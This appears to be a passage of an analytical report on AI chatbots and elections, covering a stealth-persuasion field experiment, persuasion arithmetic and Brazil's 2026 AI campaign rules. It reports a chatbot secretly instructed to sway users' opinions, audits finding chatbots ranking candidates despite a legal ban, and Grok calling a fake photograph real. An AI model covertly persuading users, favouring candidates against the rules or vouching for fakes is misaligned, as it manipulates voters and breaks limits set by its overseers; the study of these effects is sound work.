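One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue, whenever the subject fitted naturally, against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, but one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up in talk about jobs, money or AI.

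Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error on the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero.

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent, but the rest never saw basic income mentioned in two months of regular use.

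People in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the second group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot tried harder to persuade users would probably lose more of them.

### Why the results are compatible

An experiment that arranges a conversation measures how much that conversation changes people's views. The result of the field experiment also depends on how often such conversations happen, how long they go on and how long their effect lasts.

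The figures from Velez and colleagues can be used to separate the effect of lack of exposure from the argument's weaker effect on people who heard it. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on people who heard the argument because of the experiment. Lack of exposure therefore halved the effect, but even those who heard the argument moved only a fifth as much as people in the overt conversation.

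The rest of the gap comes from a weaker message and the passage of time. A typical stealth conversation included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the overt one. The researchers also questioned the overt group immediately afterwards, whereas a stealth mention might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations gave an opening to raise basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument doubled to 0.14 SD. That comparison is not a clean experiment, because people's own behaviour determined who was in it.

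In a separate online test, a single conversation with either of the service's two models moved opinion on basic income by more than 0.5 standard deviations. When the researchers paid users of the service to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar secret instructions, opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

The field experiment is good evidence that a company could not achieve much by quietly adding one instruction to its chatbot. It is weaker evidence about other methods, because the instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the models to persuade, and they tested only one issue. But people's views on that issue should be easy to change, and a chatbot arguing about a famous candidate would probably do worse.

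Language models may sometimes persuade people without anyone intending it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations, in some of which models gave information or advice without being told to persuade. Of the 7,657 replies they examined, all but three contained a persuasive technique. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which would cover most answers that give a reason. They did not test whether anyone's opinion changed.

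The field experiment also provides little evidence about people who raise politics themselves. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01 per cent. But a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. If election questions were spread evenly among users, someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have a one-in-three chance of asking at least one. The true share of such users who ask is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely, who are also the hardest to persuade, ask more of these questions.

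### From conversations to votes

The effect on an election depends on two numbers:

**Net vote shift = share of voters reached × share of those reached who switch**

In a two-way race with a lead of 3.6 points, almost exactly Lula's margin in October 2026, a switch of 1.8 per cent of voters would erase the lead. To achieve that, the challenger has to reach 18 per cent of the electorate if 10 per cent of those reached switch, or 90 per cent if only 2 per cent do.

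The experiments suggest rates towards the lower end for well-known candidates. The American conversations raised a candidate's vote share by about 2 points, and the Canadian ones by 5 to 7. Some of those gains came from undecided voters, who change the lead by one vote, whereas voters who switch candidates change it by two. The shifts on policy issues shouldn't be used in this formula, because they are much larger than any found for votes in a presidential race. In the British contest with debaters, 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI.

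Only the leader's supporters can switch to the challenger, which also makes conversion harder. If a campaign reaches both sides equally in a close race, it has to convert about 20 per cent of the leader's supporters it reaches to convert 10 per cent of everyone it reaches. If only a third of the effect lasts a month, a 10 per cent conversion rate a month before the election falls to about 3.3 per cent by polling day. The challenger would then have to reach 54 per cent of voters, or wait until the last few days to campaign.

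The challenger needs to convert even more voters if the leader also has a chatbot. Suppose the leader's campaign reaches a tenth of voters and converts 10 per cent of them. That wins back 1 per cent of the electorate, so the challenger now needs 2.8 per cent.

| Challenger's conversion rate | Reach needed with no rival chatbot | Reach needed if the rival wins back 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 18 per cent of voters | 28 per cent |
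| 5 per cent | 36 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 90 per cent | Impossible |

If both sides have equally good models and equal reach, the models' effects cancel out, however many people change their minds. Good models are cheap enough for most serious campaigns. The advantage would then go to the side that can reach more people, which is Garimella's argument about the BJP applied to language models.

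Getting people to talk to a chatbot is difficult. Chen and colleagues ran adverts on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to do so. The adverts reached 8,253 users, of whom 73, or 0.9 per cent, made at least two statements to the chatbot. If every Brazilian voter saw such an advert and responded at the same rate, about 1.4 million people would have a conversation. If those conversations changed the votes of 10 per cent of them, that would shift 0.09 per cent of the vote, a twentieth of what the challenger needs.

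Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot costs 48 to 74 dollars for each vote gained, compared with 100 dollars for YouTube adverts. This comparison favours the chatbot, because they assumed that all of its effect in a survey would survive in real life, but only 1 per cent of an advert's effect would. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, a vote gained through adverts would cost about 7 dollars, far less than one gained through a chatbot.

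The owner of a popular chatbot would not have to buy an audience. If 40 per cent of voters used a chatbot that shifted votes among its users by 1 point, as in the stealth experiment, it would move 0.4 per cent of the electorate. That is too little to overturn Lula's margin, but the same shift away from Kenyatta would have forced a runoff in Kenya in 2013.

### Whether the results transfer

Only one of these studies included any of the four countries. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, 2,762 of them in India and the rest in Britain and the United States. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, or read cards that favoured one side. Across the three countries combined, the model changed more opinions on policy than the cards did. Telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to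 fear or guilt, made it no more effective on policy.

Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a good reason not to assume that Western figures apply elsewhere. The comparisons covered how often people changed their answers or agreed to sign, donate or spend. They did not isolate how much the model added to the effect of the cards in each country, so they do not show whether Indians are easier or harder for a chatbot to persuade. The participants also came from online work platforms, so they were probably very unlike the villagers whose WhatsApp messages Garimella collects.

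*Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes a randomised trial that researchers planned to run on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 election. People who doubted the electoral system would have short conversations with an AI designed to make them think critically about conspiracy theories. The researchers had reported no results by early December. Any results will show whether a chatbot can restore trust in elections, but not whether one can win votes for a candidate.

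There appears to be no published experiment on persuasion by chatbots in Kenya or the Philippines, and none on whether chatbots change vote choice in India or Brazil. Any forecast for these countries has to rely on what is known about why conversations with chatbots persuade people elsewhere.

Language matters because the models persuade with facts. Current models write well in Portuguese, Hindi and Swahili, and the large effect in Poland suggests that persuasion does not depend on the electorate speaking English. But a model has much less information about a Kenyan county race than about an American presidential one. It might run out of facts sooner and be less persuasive, or it might make more false claims, with fewer fact-checkers able to catch them.

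Lin and colleagues found their evidence on trust in AI by searching their data afterwards, so it is tentative. Canadians who trusted AI more also changed their views more, and older Poles changed theirs less than younger ones. Kenyan and Filipino voters are younger on average than Polish voters, which might make them easier to persuade.

A chatbot can persuade only the people who use it. Where only 36 per cent of people are online, as in much of Africa, a chatbot that persuaded 5 per cent of its users would shift just 1.8 per cent of the population, even if everyone online used it. In Brazil, where WhatsApp is nearly universal, a campaign could message voters instead of waiting for them to visit a website. Long replies are awkward to read on a phone, but the AI that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted to about 50 words a message was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Brazil's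 electoral court had forbidden chatbots to recommend candidates, but The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) found them still doing so in April.

**Voice calls** could reach people who do not use chatbots or cannot read easily, and Indian campaigns already make millions of them. The overt experiments used typed text, so they are weak evidence about calls. A spoken conversation would remove much of the AI's speed advantage, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud and most people would interrupt or hang up. Cloning a familiar politician's voice might offset some of that loss, but nobody has measured whether it does.

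Party loyalty could make voters in these countries either easier or harder for language models to persuade. The loose parties and shifting alliances of Kenya and the Philippines may leave more voters open to argument, as voters were in Canada. Brazil's presidential races have lately been closer to the American pattern, with candidates or families about whom voters already have strong feelings. But a Kenyan who votes for the politician who paid the school fees, or for the leader of a regional bloc, has reasons that facts about policy don't address. The models in these experiments persuaded people mostly on policy, while much of the competition for votes in all four countries is about other things.

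## Brazil's 2026 election under strict AI rules

On 2 March 2026, seven months before the first round, the seven judges of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously approved Resolution 23.755, which tightened the rules on AI in election campaigns. The court did not wait for proof that chatbots can win votes. Richter (2026) reports in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that one aim was to keep algorithms from interfering with voters' free choice. The election is a good test of how far campaigns, platforms and AI companies follow such rules when a powerful court backs them, but it reveals little about how the rules affected the vote, because there is no election without them for comparison.

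### What the resolution requires

A campaign that uses AI to make or alter pictures, sound or video for its advertising must say so prominently and name the technology. The notice goes at the start of an audio clip, in a watermark on a picture and on every page of a leaflet. Most of these rules date from 2024. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) also requires platforms that sell political promotion to give advertisers a field for declaring AI use.

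Since 2024 Brazil has banned synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's likeness or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban covers living, dead and fictional people, and it applies even if the content is labelled or the person agreed. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, point out that the electoral courts had not settled whether to read the ban literally, which would make any AI likeness of a person illegal, even an obvious joke, or to limit it to content that looks real. The March resolution did not change the wording, so campaigns began the year without knowing which reading applied.

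During a blackout from 72 hours before each vote to 24 hours after it, nobody may post, repost or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. For the runoff on Sunday 25 October, that meant from Thursday to Monday. Boselli and colleagues presume that the judges had in mind a fake video that appeared hours before the 2025 Buenos Aires election. It showed former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing an ally's candidacy and telling people to vote for a rival. The deepfake ban already covers a video like that, so the blackout goes further only if it also stops lawful, labelled content. That was probably the intention, though the wording is not entirely clear.

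Platforms share liability if they do not immediately remove certain posts, including synthetic content that lacks a label or breaks a ban. Once the court has ordered a post removed, platforms that know of the order must also take down identical or nearly identical copies without a further order. They must remove false claims that discredit the voting machines even without a court order, but they must tell the user why and allow an appeal. Boselli and colleagues welcome this right of appeal but think it is too narrow because it covers only certain kinds of paid promotion.

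Judges can also reverse the burden of proof when it is too hard for a complainant to show that a video is an illegal fake. The judge may then require whoever posted it to explain how they used AI and to prove that the information is true. This helps victims of convincing fakes, but a campaign could use the rule against a genuine video of its own candidate. Someone who filmed a speech on a phone may have no way to prove they did not use AI.

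The rule on chatbots was new in 2026. Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, "even if requested by the user". The systems also may not give political opinions or favour anyone indirectly. A further clause forbids the systems to generate sexual images of candidates.

The penalties differ by rule. In a companion resolution, TSE (2026) classes illegal synthetic content as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power. A winning candidate can lose office over a serious abuse of this kind, as the court warned after the mass-messaging cases of 2018. The chatbot rule has no penalty of its own. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told the news agency AFP that the court could impose daily fines, but nobody knew in advance how large they would be.

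The rules have two large gaps. First, the advertising rules exempt messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups with the recipients' consent. A false video in a family WhatsApp group therefore falls largely outside them, although WhatsApp was the channel that caused the most concern in 2018. Second, only platforms that sell political promotion must write a compliance plan with measurable targets, so a chatbot company that sells none does not need one. The resolution also does not clearly require platforms to publish their plans.

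### What the chatbots answered

The ban on recommendations is the easiest rule to check, because anyone can ask a chatbot whom to vote for. The most systematic test is *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026), from ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro. Its researchers opened a new free account with each of seven chatbots and began a new conversation for every question, so that earlier chats could not influence the answers. They asked who the candidates were, whom to vote for, who was best on crime, health or the economy, and whether Brazilian elections could be trusted. They asked one of the nine questions, about the best candidate for governor, separately for five states, which gave 13 answers per chatbot and 91 in all.

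| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates | Answers linking to official sources (of 13) | Answers with factual errors (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 100 per cent | 2 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 100 per cent | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 91 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 82 per cent | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 73 per cent | 3 | 1 |
| Claude | 17 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Meta AI | 0 per cent | 0 | 1 |

Six of the seven chatbots ranked or prioritised candidates in at least some answers. Only 12 per cent of all answers linked to an official source such as the electoral court or a party, while 55 per cent cited news outlets or polls. Each chatbot's ranking percentage apparently rests on 11 or 12 answers, so one different answer would move it by eight or nine points. Chance could easily explain the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT, but not the wider one between Grok and Claude.

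These were not breaches, because the researchers ran the test in March, before the court published the resolution. They also defined ranking very broadly. No court had yet interpreted the rule, so they counted any ordering of candidates, whatever it was based on. When they asked DeepSeek whom to vote for, it declined to choose and then reported recent polls with Lula in first place, the same list a newspaper reader would have seen.

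A chatbot can also influence voters without ranking candidates. When asked who was best on crime, Claude described each candidate's policies, but added that Lula's security bill was unlikely to help him at the polls and quoted analysts who criticised hard-line policing. A judge would have to decide whether that amounts to indirect favouritism. If the rule is read strictly enough, almost any useful summary of a political argument could break it.

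Meta AI came closest to full compliance, mainly by avoiding the subject. It ranked no candidates, but it cited no sources, and when the researchers asked who was running, it could not find any candidates for 2026. Perplexity cited news outlets or polls in 12 of its 13 answers, but one answer wrongly stated that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026. ITS Rio recorded no errors for ChatGPT, but one ChatGPT answer named Jair Bolsonaro as a likely contender after the courts had barred him from office, so the error count is probably too low.

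AFP tested chatbots again in April, after the rules had taken effect, and its results are better evidence that the rules were being broken. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all still ranked candidates. ChatGPT gave an "honest conclusion" that the "technically" best options were two right-wing governors, one of whom had ruled out running. Lula ranked between second and fifth on the chatbots' lists, while Flávio Bolsonaro ranked last or did not appear. Grok also told users that a fake photograph of Flávio Bolsonaro with a banker under investigation was real, and gave a date for the supposed meeting.

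OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT "not to favor candidates" and was still refining its models. Google said that Gemini's answers depend on what users ask and do not necessarily reflect the company's views. AFP's test was small, and it took place six months before the vote, so the chatbots may have improved by October. ITS Rio planned to repeat its audit during the campaign, which would show whether they had.

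The answers probably hurt Flávio Bolsonaro more than Lula in April, if they had any effect. Yet that month Flávio Bolsonaro urged his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is". Many X users were already asking Grok for voting advice.

### Counting AI-made posts

The fact-checking organisation Lupa tracked AI-made posts from 16 August, when the official campaign began. Its first count, which is the most detailed, covered 11 days. Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reports that Lupa found that 282 of 314 suspicious items from social networks and messaging apps used AI. Lula appeared in 115 of them and Flávio Bolsonaro in 56. Facebook accounted for 202 cases and Instagram for 62.

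At least 37 items from candidates' official accounts carried no label. These items are the clearest evidence that campaigns broke the rules, which clearly required them to label what they made. Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, stressed that the accounts were not anonymous.

| Period | AI-made posts found | Posts per day | Share without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August to 28 September | 920 | 21 | 60 per cent |
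| 16 August to about 24 October | 1,423 | 20 | 54 per cent |

The dates in the first row come from Bezerra's *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (2026), and the labelling figures come from Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). The second row comes from The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026), published the day before the runoff.

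The difference between the two rows suggests that labelling improved. Of the 503 posts Lupa added after 28 September, about 44 per cent had no label, compared with 60 per cent before. Campaigns and platforms may have become more careful as the vote approached. But the change could also come from the mix of posts Lupa happened to find, because official accounts have more reason to use labels than ordinary users do.

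The totals are a poor measure of how much AI content Brazilians saw. Twenty posts a day is tiny for a country with 158.7 million voters. The rate also hardly changed as the campaign intensified, so it may reflect how many posts Lupa's staff could check. The tally counts a post that nobody saw the same as one with a huge audience, and AI-made videos supporting candidates drew millions of views. Such a project also misses most of what circulates in private WhatsApp groups.

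Not everyone who posted without a label committed an offence. The duty to label falls on whoever is responsible for election advertising, and a voter's joke about a candidate may not count as advertising. Agência Brasil's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) reports that ordinary users were responsible for a large part of the 920 posts.

Lupa classified 554 of the 920 posts as deepfakes, but they may not all have been illegal. The count includes still pictures, whereas the 2024 ban refers to audio and video, and Lupa's staff had to judge for themselves what looked real. Even so, hundreds of realistic fakes in six weeks show that the ban did not remove them from public platforms.

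It is harder to say whether the ban reduced their number. Lupa recorded a 308 per cent rise in AI-made false content between 2024 and 2025, while the 2024 rules were already in force, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). But the tools were also getting better and cheaper, so the rise might have been steeper without the rules.

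### Jair Bolsonaro's avatar

The best-known AI video of the election deceived almost nobody. On 25 July the Liberal Party held its convention in São Paulo to launch Flávio Bolsonaro's candidacy. His father was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt, and could not attend. The party instead showed a giant AI-generated avatar of him, which asked the audience in a synthetic voice to welcome his son with open arms. The former president was under an order to stay silent (Stan, 2026, *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway*).

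Read literally, the 2024 ban prohibited this video because it recreated a living person's face and voice to help a candidate, and the ban applied even with his consent. But people at the convention knew where Jair Bolsonaro was. The avatar was useful to the campaign because it let a popular politician endorse his son when he could not do so in person.

On 1 September, the TSE voted four to three not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. The judges reasoned that the video was made for a private party event before his candidacy was official, and was not advertising for the public, according to AP's *Electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). AFP's *La justice autorise la vidéo IA du candidat Flavio Bolsonaro* (2026) also stresses that the event came before the official campaign.

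In a separate vote of five to two, the judges defined a deepfake in election advertising as synthetic content realistic enough to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or speech of any living, dead or fictional person. Coura (2026), in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*, reports that the majority required both realism and plausibility. The court therefore chose the narrower of the two readings, five weeks before the first round.

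This definition lets campaigns use obvious caricature, as Indian consultants did in 2024, but it still covers invented people if they look real. *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026) reports that the campaign also featured avatars of fake political analysts. A made-up analyst harms no real person's reputation, but viewers may trust an opinion more if they think it comes from an independent expert.

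The other part of the ruling leaves a gap. A party can show a realistic avatar at a private event before the campaign starts, and the press and supporters will spread the pictures. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, calls the avatar the most talked-about deepfake of the election. The gap mattered more to Flávio Bolsonaro and his party, who led the political use of deepfakes before the campaign. Motta (2026), in *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento*, cites this finding from a Brazilian observatory of AI in elections. Lula was the target of one in four AI items in the same period, and Flávio Bolsonaro was the second most frequent target, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA publicados* (2026).

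The judges also had to separate lies from ordinary political attacks. In a decision of 14 August on AI content, they unanimously upheld an order granting part of the complainant's request (TSE, 2026). They distinguished criticism, which expresses an opinion or a rhetorical association, from a claim that a candidate did something specific, which needs at least some basis in fact. The distinction is sensible, but a court has to apply it to one post at a time, and a campaign can use a model to produce another version in seconds.

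### The dispute over Meta

The most serious accusation of the runoff was about a platform's decisions, not AI-made content. During the campaign, Instagram blocked Lula's account. His campaign accused Meta of bias, which the company denied. CTRL+Z and three rights groups called for an investigation, and prosecutors asked a court for daily fines for each account taken offline.

The evidence for the block is much stronger than the evidence for bias against the left. CTRL+Z relied on user reports, and the users who send such reports are not a random sample of those affected. Suppose Meta wrongly restricts 50 left-wing accounts and 50 right-wing ones. If 60 per cent of the left-wing users complain to CTRL+Z but only 20 per cent of the right-wing users do, it will receive 30 complaints from the left and 10 from the right, even though Meta treated both sides equally. The reports can show that Meta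 made mistakes that hurt people, but not that it made more of them against the left.

Technical failure is another possible explanation. Capoccia writes that faults and errors on social media damaged campaigns during the election, and EU DisinfoLab described restrictions on political accounts as "technical incidents". A fault that takes a candidate offline in the last days of a close race can do as much harm as deliberate bias, but it calls for a different remedy, such as a guaranteed way to restore an account within hours.

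The new rules may have made mistaken removals more likely, because a platform that shares liability for illegal posts it leaves up has a reason to remove doubtful ones quickly. The resolution offers some protection by letting platforms delete profiles on their own initiative only if they are fake or automated, and a president's official account is obviously neither. But a temporary block may not count as deletion, and there is no evidence that fear of liability caused this one.

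Meta could help settle the question of bias with its own records. An investigator would need a list of every political account and post that the company restricted during the campaign, with the reason and the time it took to restore each one. The investigator could then compare left-wing and right-wing accounts that had done similar things. If Meta had restricted one side more often or taken longer to restore its accounts and posts, that would be good evidence of unequal treatment, whether or not anyone at Meta intended it.

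No outsider can do this at present. For *Ninguém sabe como os algoritmos funcionam*, Altoé (2026) interviewed Arthur Ituassu, who studies political communication at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. Ituassu thinks the platforms' lack of transparency makes people suspect manipulation and favouritism, and that candidates can no longer campaign without the platforms. In *Inteligência Artificial*, a guide to AI content for the 2026 election, Meta reports spending more than 30 billion dollars on safety and security since 2016, but that figure doesn't address a complaint about how it treated particular accounts in Brazil.

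Public compliance plans would have helped. Boselli and colleagues warned in March that the plans could become a formality if nobody outside the court could read them. Article 19, one of the organisations behind their analysis, later joined the call for an investigation of Meta, so it is not neutral in the dispute. But publishing the plans would also help Meta if the company's records showed equal treatment.

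### Flávio Bolsonaro and the courts

Flávio Bolsonaro's supporters had reasons to doubt that the election was fair. The TSE writes the campaign rules and also judges disputes under them. In 2023 it barred Flávio's father from office, and the Supreme Court, three of whose members sit on the TSE, later convicted him. To those who think these decisions were political, broad powers to remove posts during a campaign look like another way to silence the same side. The resolution's vague wording makes that fear more reasonable, because it gives judges a lot of freedom to decide what counts as indirect favouritism or a realistic fake.

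The record in 2026 gives less support to the idea that the TSE used its AI rules against Flávio Bolsonaro. His father, Jair Bolsonaro, had appointed two of the judges who voted for the resolution to the Supreme Court: Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted it, and André Mendonça. Nunes Marques told the other judges that the changes were not meant to threaten and punish those taking part in the election. The TSE then ruled in Flávio's favour in the campaign's most prominent AI case. If companies had obeyed the chatbot ban, it would also have prevented the lists in AFP's April test, which put him last or left him out.

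Capoccia reports that when he called for an annulment after the runoff, he particularly criticised a Supreme Court decision to keep polling stations open longer, an objection unrelated to AI. She also reports that he then flew to the United States to escape an investigation into money laundering and tax evasion.

### What the result can show

Lula won the runoff by 51.78 per cent to 48.22, having trailed by about two points in the first round. Other candidates had taken about 8 per cent of the first-round vote, and their supporters had to choose again or stay at home. If everyone else had voted the same way twice, Lula would have needed about 85 per cent of those votes to reach his final share. Changes in turnout could also account for part of the gain. The reversal therefore does not by itself show that something online changed voters' minds in the three weeks between rounds.

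Lula's victory also does not show that fakes are ineffective, even though he was their main target. He might have won by more without them. Presidents attract more attacks than challengers because more people know them. Someone who thinks Meta suppressed Lula's posts can likewise argue that he won despite the suppression. All these claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which the election result does not show.

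AI was also only one influence among many, and television and radio still do much to shape Brazilian campaigns. AP reports that before the first round, broadcasters had to set aside 14 minutes a day for 30-second campaign advertisements, plus separate 12-and-a-half-minute blocks for presidential candidates. Both sides used social media and appeared in AI-made posts, so their efforts may have partly cancelled out.

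Rough arithmetic makes it unlikely that chatbots decided this election. A 2025 survey by the Brazilian research group Aláfia Lab, which Boselli and colleagues cite, found that 9.7 per cent of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information. If the same share of voters did so in October, chatbots would have had to switch about 18 per cent of them from Flávio Bolsonaro to Lula to account for the whole margin. In the American experiments with Harris and Trump, conversations designed to persuade moved a candidate's vote share by only about two points. Use of chatbots has probably grown since the survey, but even if the share had doubled, chatbots would have had to switch about 9 per cent of users. They could still have moved the result by a few tenths of a percentage point without anyone being able to tell.

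So far, no published study appears to have measured the effect of AI-made content or the new rules on Brazilian voters in 2026. The randomised trial planned on WhatsApp may show whether a chatbot can restore trust in the voting system. That question became more urgent after the runoff, when a candidate with 48 per cent of the vote rejected the result.
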